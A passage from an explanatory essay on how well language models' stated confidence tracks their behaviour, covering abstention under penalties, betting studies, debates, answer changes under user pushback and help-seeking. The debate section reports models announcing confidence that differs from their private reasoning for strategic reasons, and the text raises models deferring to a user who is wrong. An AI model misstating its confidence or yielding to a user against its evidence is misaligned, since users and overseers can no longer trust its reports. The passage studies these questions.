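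These results seem to conflict with the four-phase study, but differences between the tasks may explain this. Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain below a certain confidence, whereas Wang and colleagues left them to work out that a penalty of 4 means abstaining below 80%. The second-phase prompt in the four-phase study also told the models to be cautious. Even then, Llama rarely abstained, and Gemma needed a new prompt before it would follow a threshold. The most plausible reading of both studies is that confidence affects which questions a model declines once the prompt has led it to decline some. The models seem much worse at adjusting how readily they decline to suit the penalty for a mistake.

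### Bets, changes of mind and requests for help

Models vary their behaviour more when they can choose the size of a bet. In the pilot study *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three models predicted whether six other models would answer 100 maths and logic questions correctly, and bet an imaginary currency on each prediction. Predictions with bets of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, and those with bets below 1,000 coins about 74% of the time. Bet size was therefore a fairly good confidence score itself. But these results compare bet size with accuracy, so they don't show whether a model that stated 95% confidence would bet more than one that stated 75%.

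A public bet can also serve a purpose other than expressing confidence. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) compared the confidence that models announced during debates with their private reasoning. When the bets were public and the private reasoning included a numerical estimate, the two differed in 20.4% of cases. The figure was 9.4% in ordinary debates between different models. In some cases, models wrote privately that they were betting a different amount for strategic reasons. A model that does this may still have a credence, just as a poker player who bluffs still has one about her cards. But because the confidence a model announces can depend on its audience, it is a poor measure of any credence the model has.

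Another test is whether a model's confidence affects how it responds to disagreement. Suppose a user who is right 70% of the time on such questions tells two models that Fincher did not direct *Fight Club*. By Bayes' rule, a model with a credence of 0.95 that he did should lower it to 0.89, and a model with a credence of 0.6 should lower it to 0.39. The first should therefore keep its answer and the second should change it. If both change their answers, they are probably deferring to the user. If neither does, their confidence isn't affecting how they respond.

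Some evidence suggests that a model's confidence guides what it does. Kumaran and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which models' internal confidence predicted whether they changed their answers, though they describe this evidence as correlational. The earlier experiments on retracting wrong answers provide causal evidence, because steering a model towards treating its answer as correct made it retract less often. Both results concern signals inside the network, so neither shows that a stated percentage would have predicted what the model did.

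The last phase of the four-phase study was nominally an experiment on seeking help, in which answering "5" meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. Reported confidence predicted these requests in all four models, though only marginally in DeepSeek. But no advice came, and asking carried no penalty, so a model should have asked every time if accuracy were the only goal. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether confidence also governs when a reasoning model checks a step, goes back or abandons an approach. In agent tasks, where each check takes time and money, a credence should affect how much of either the model spends before it commits. An agent that is 60% sure which file contains a bug should be more likely to run another test than one that is 95% sure, and both should run fewer tests as each test takes more time or money.
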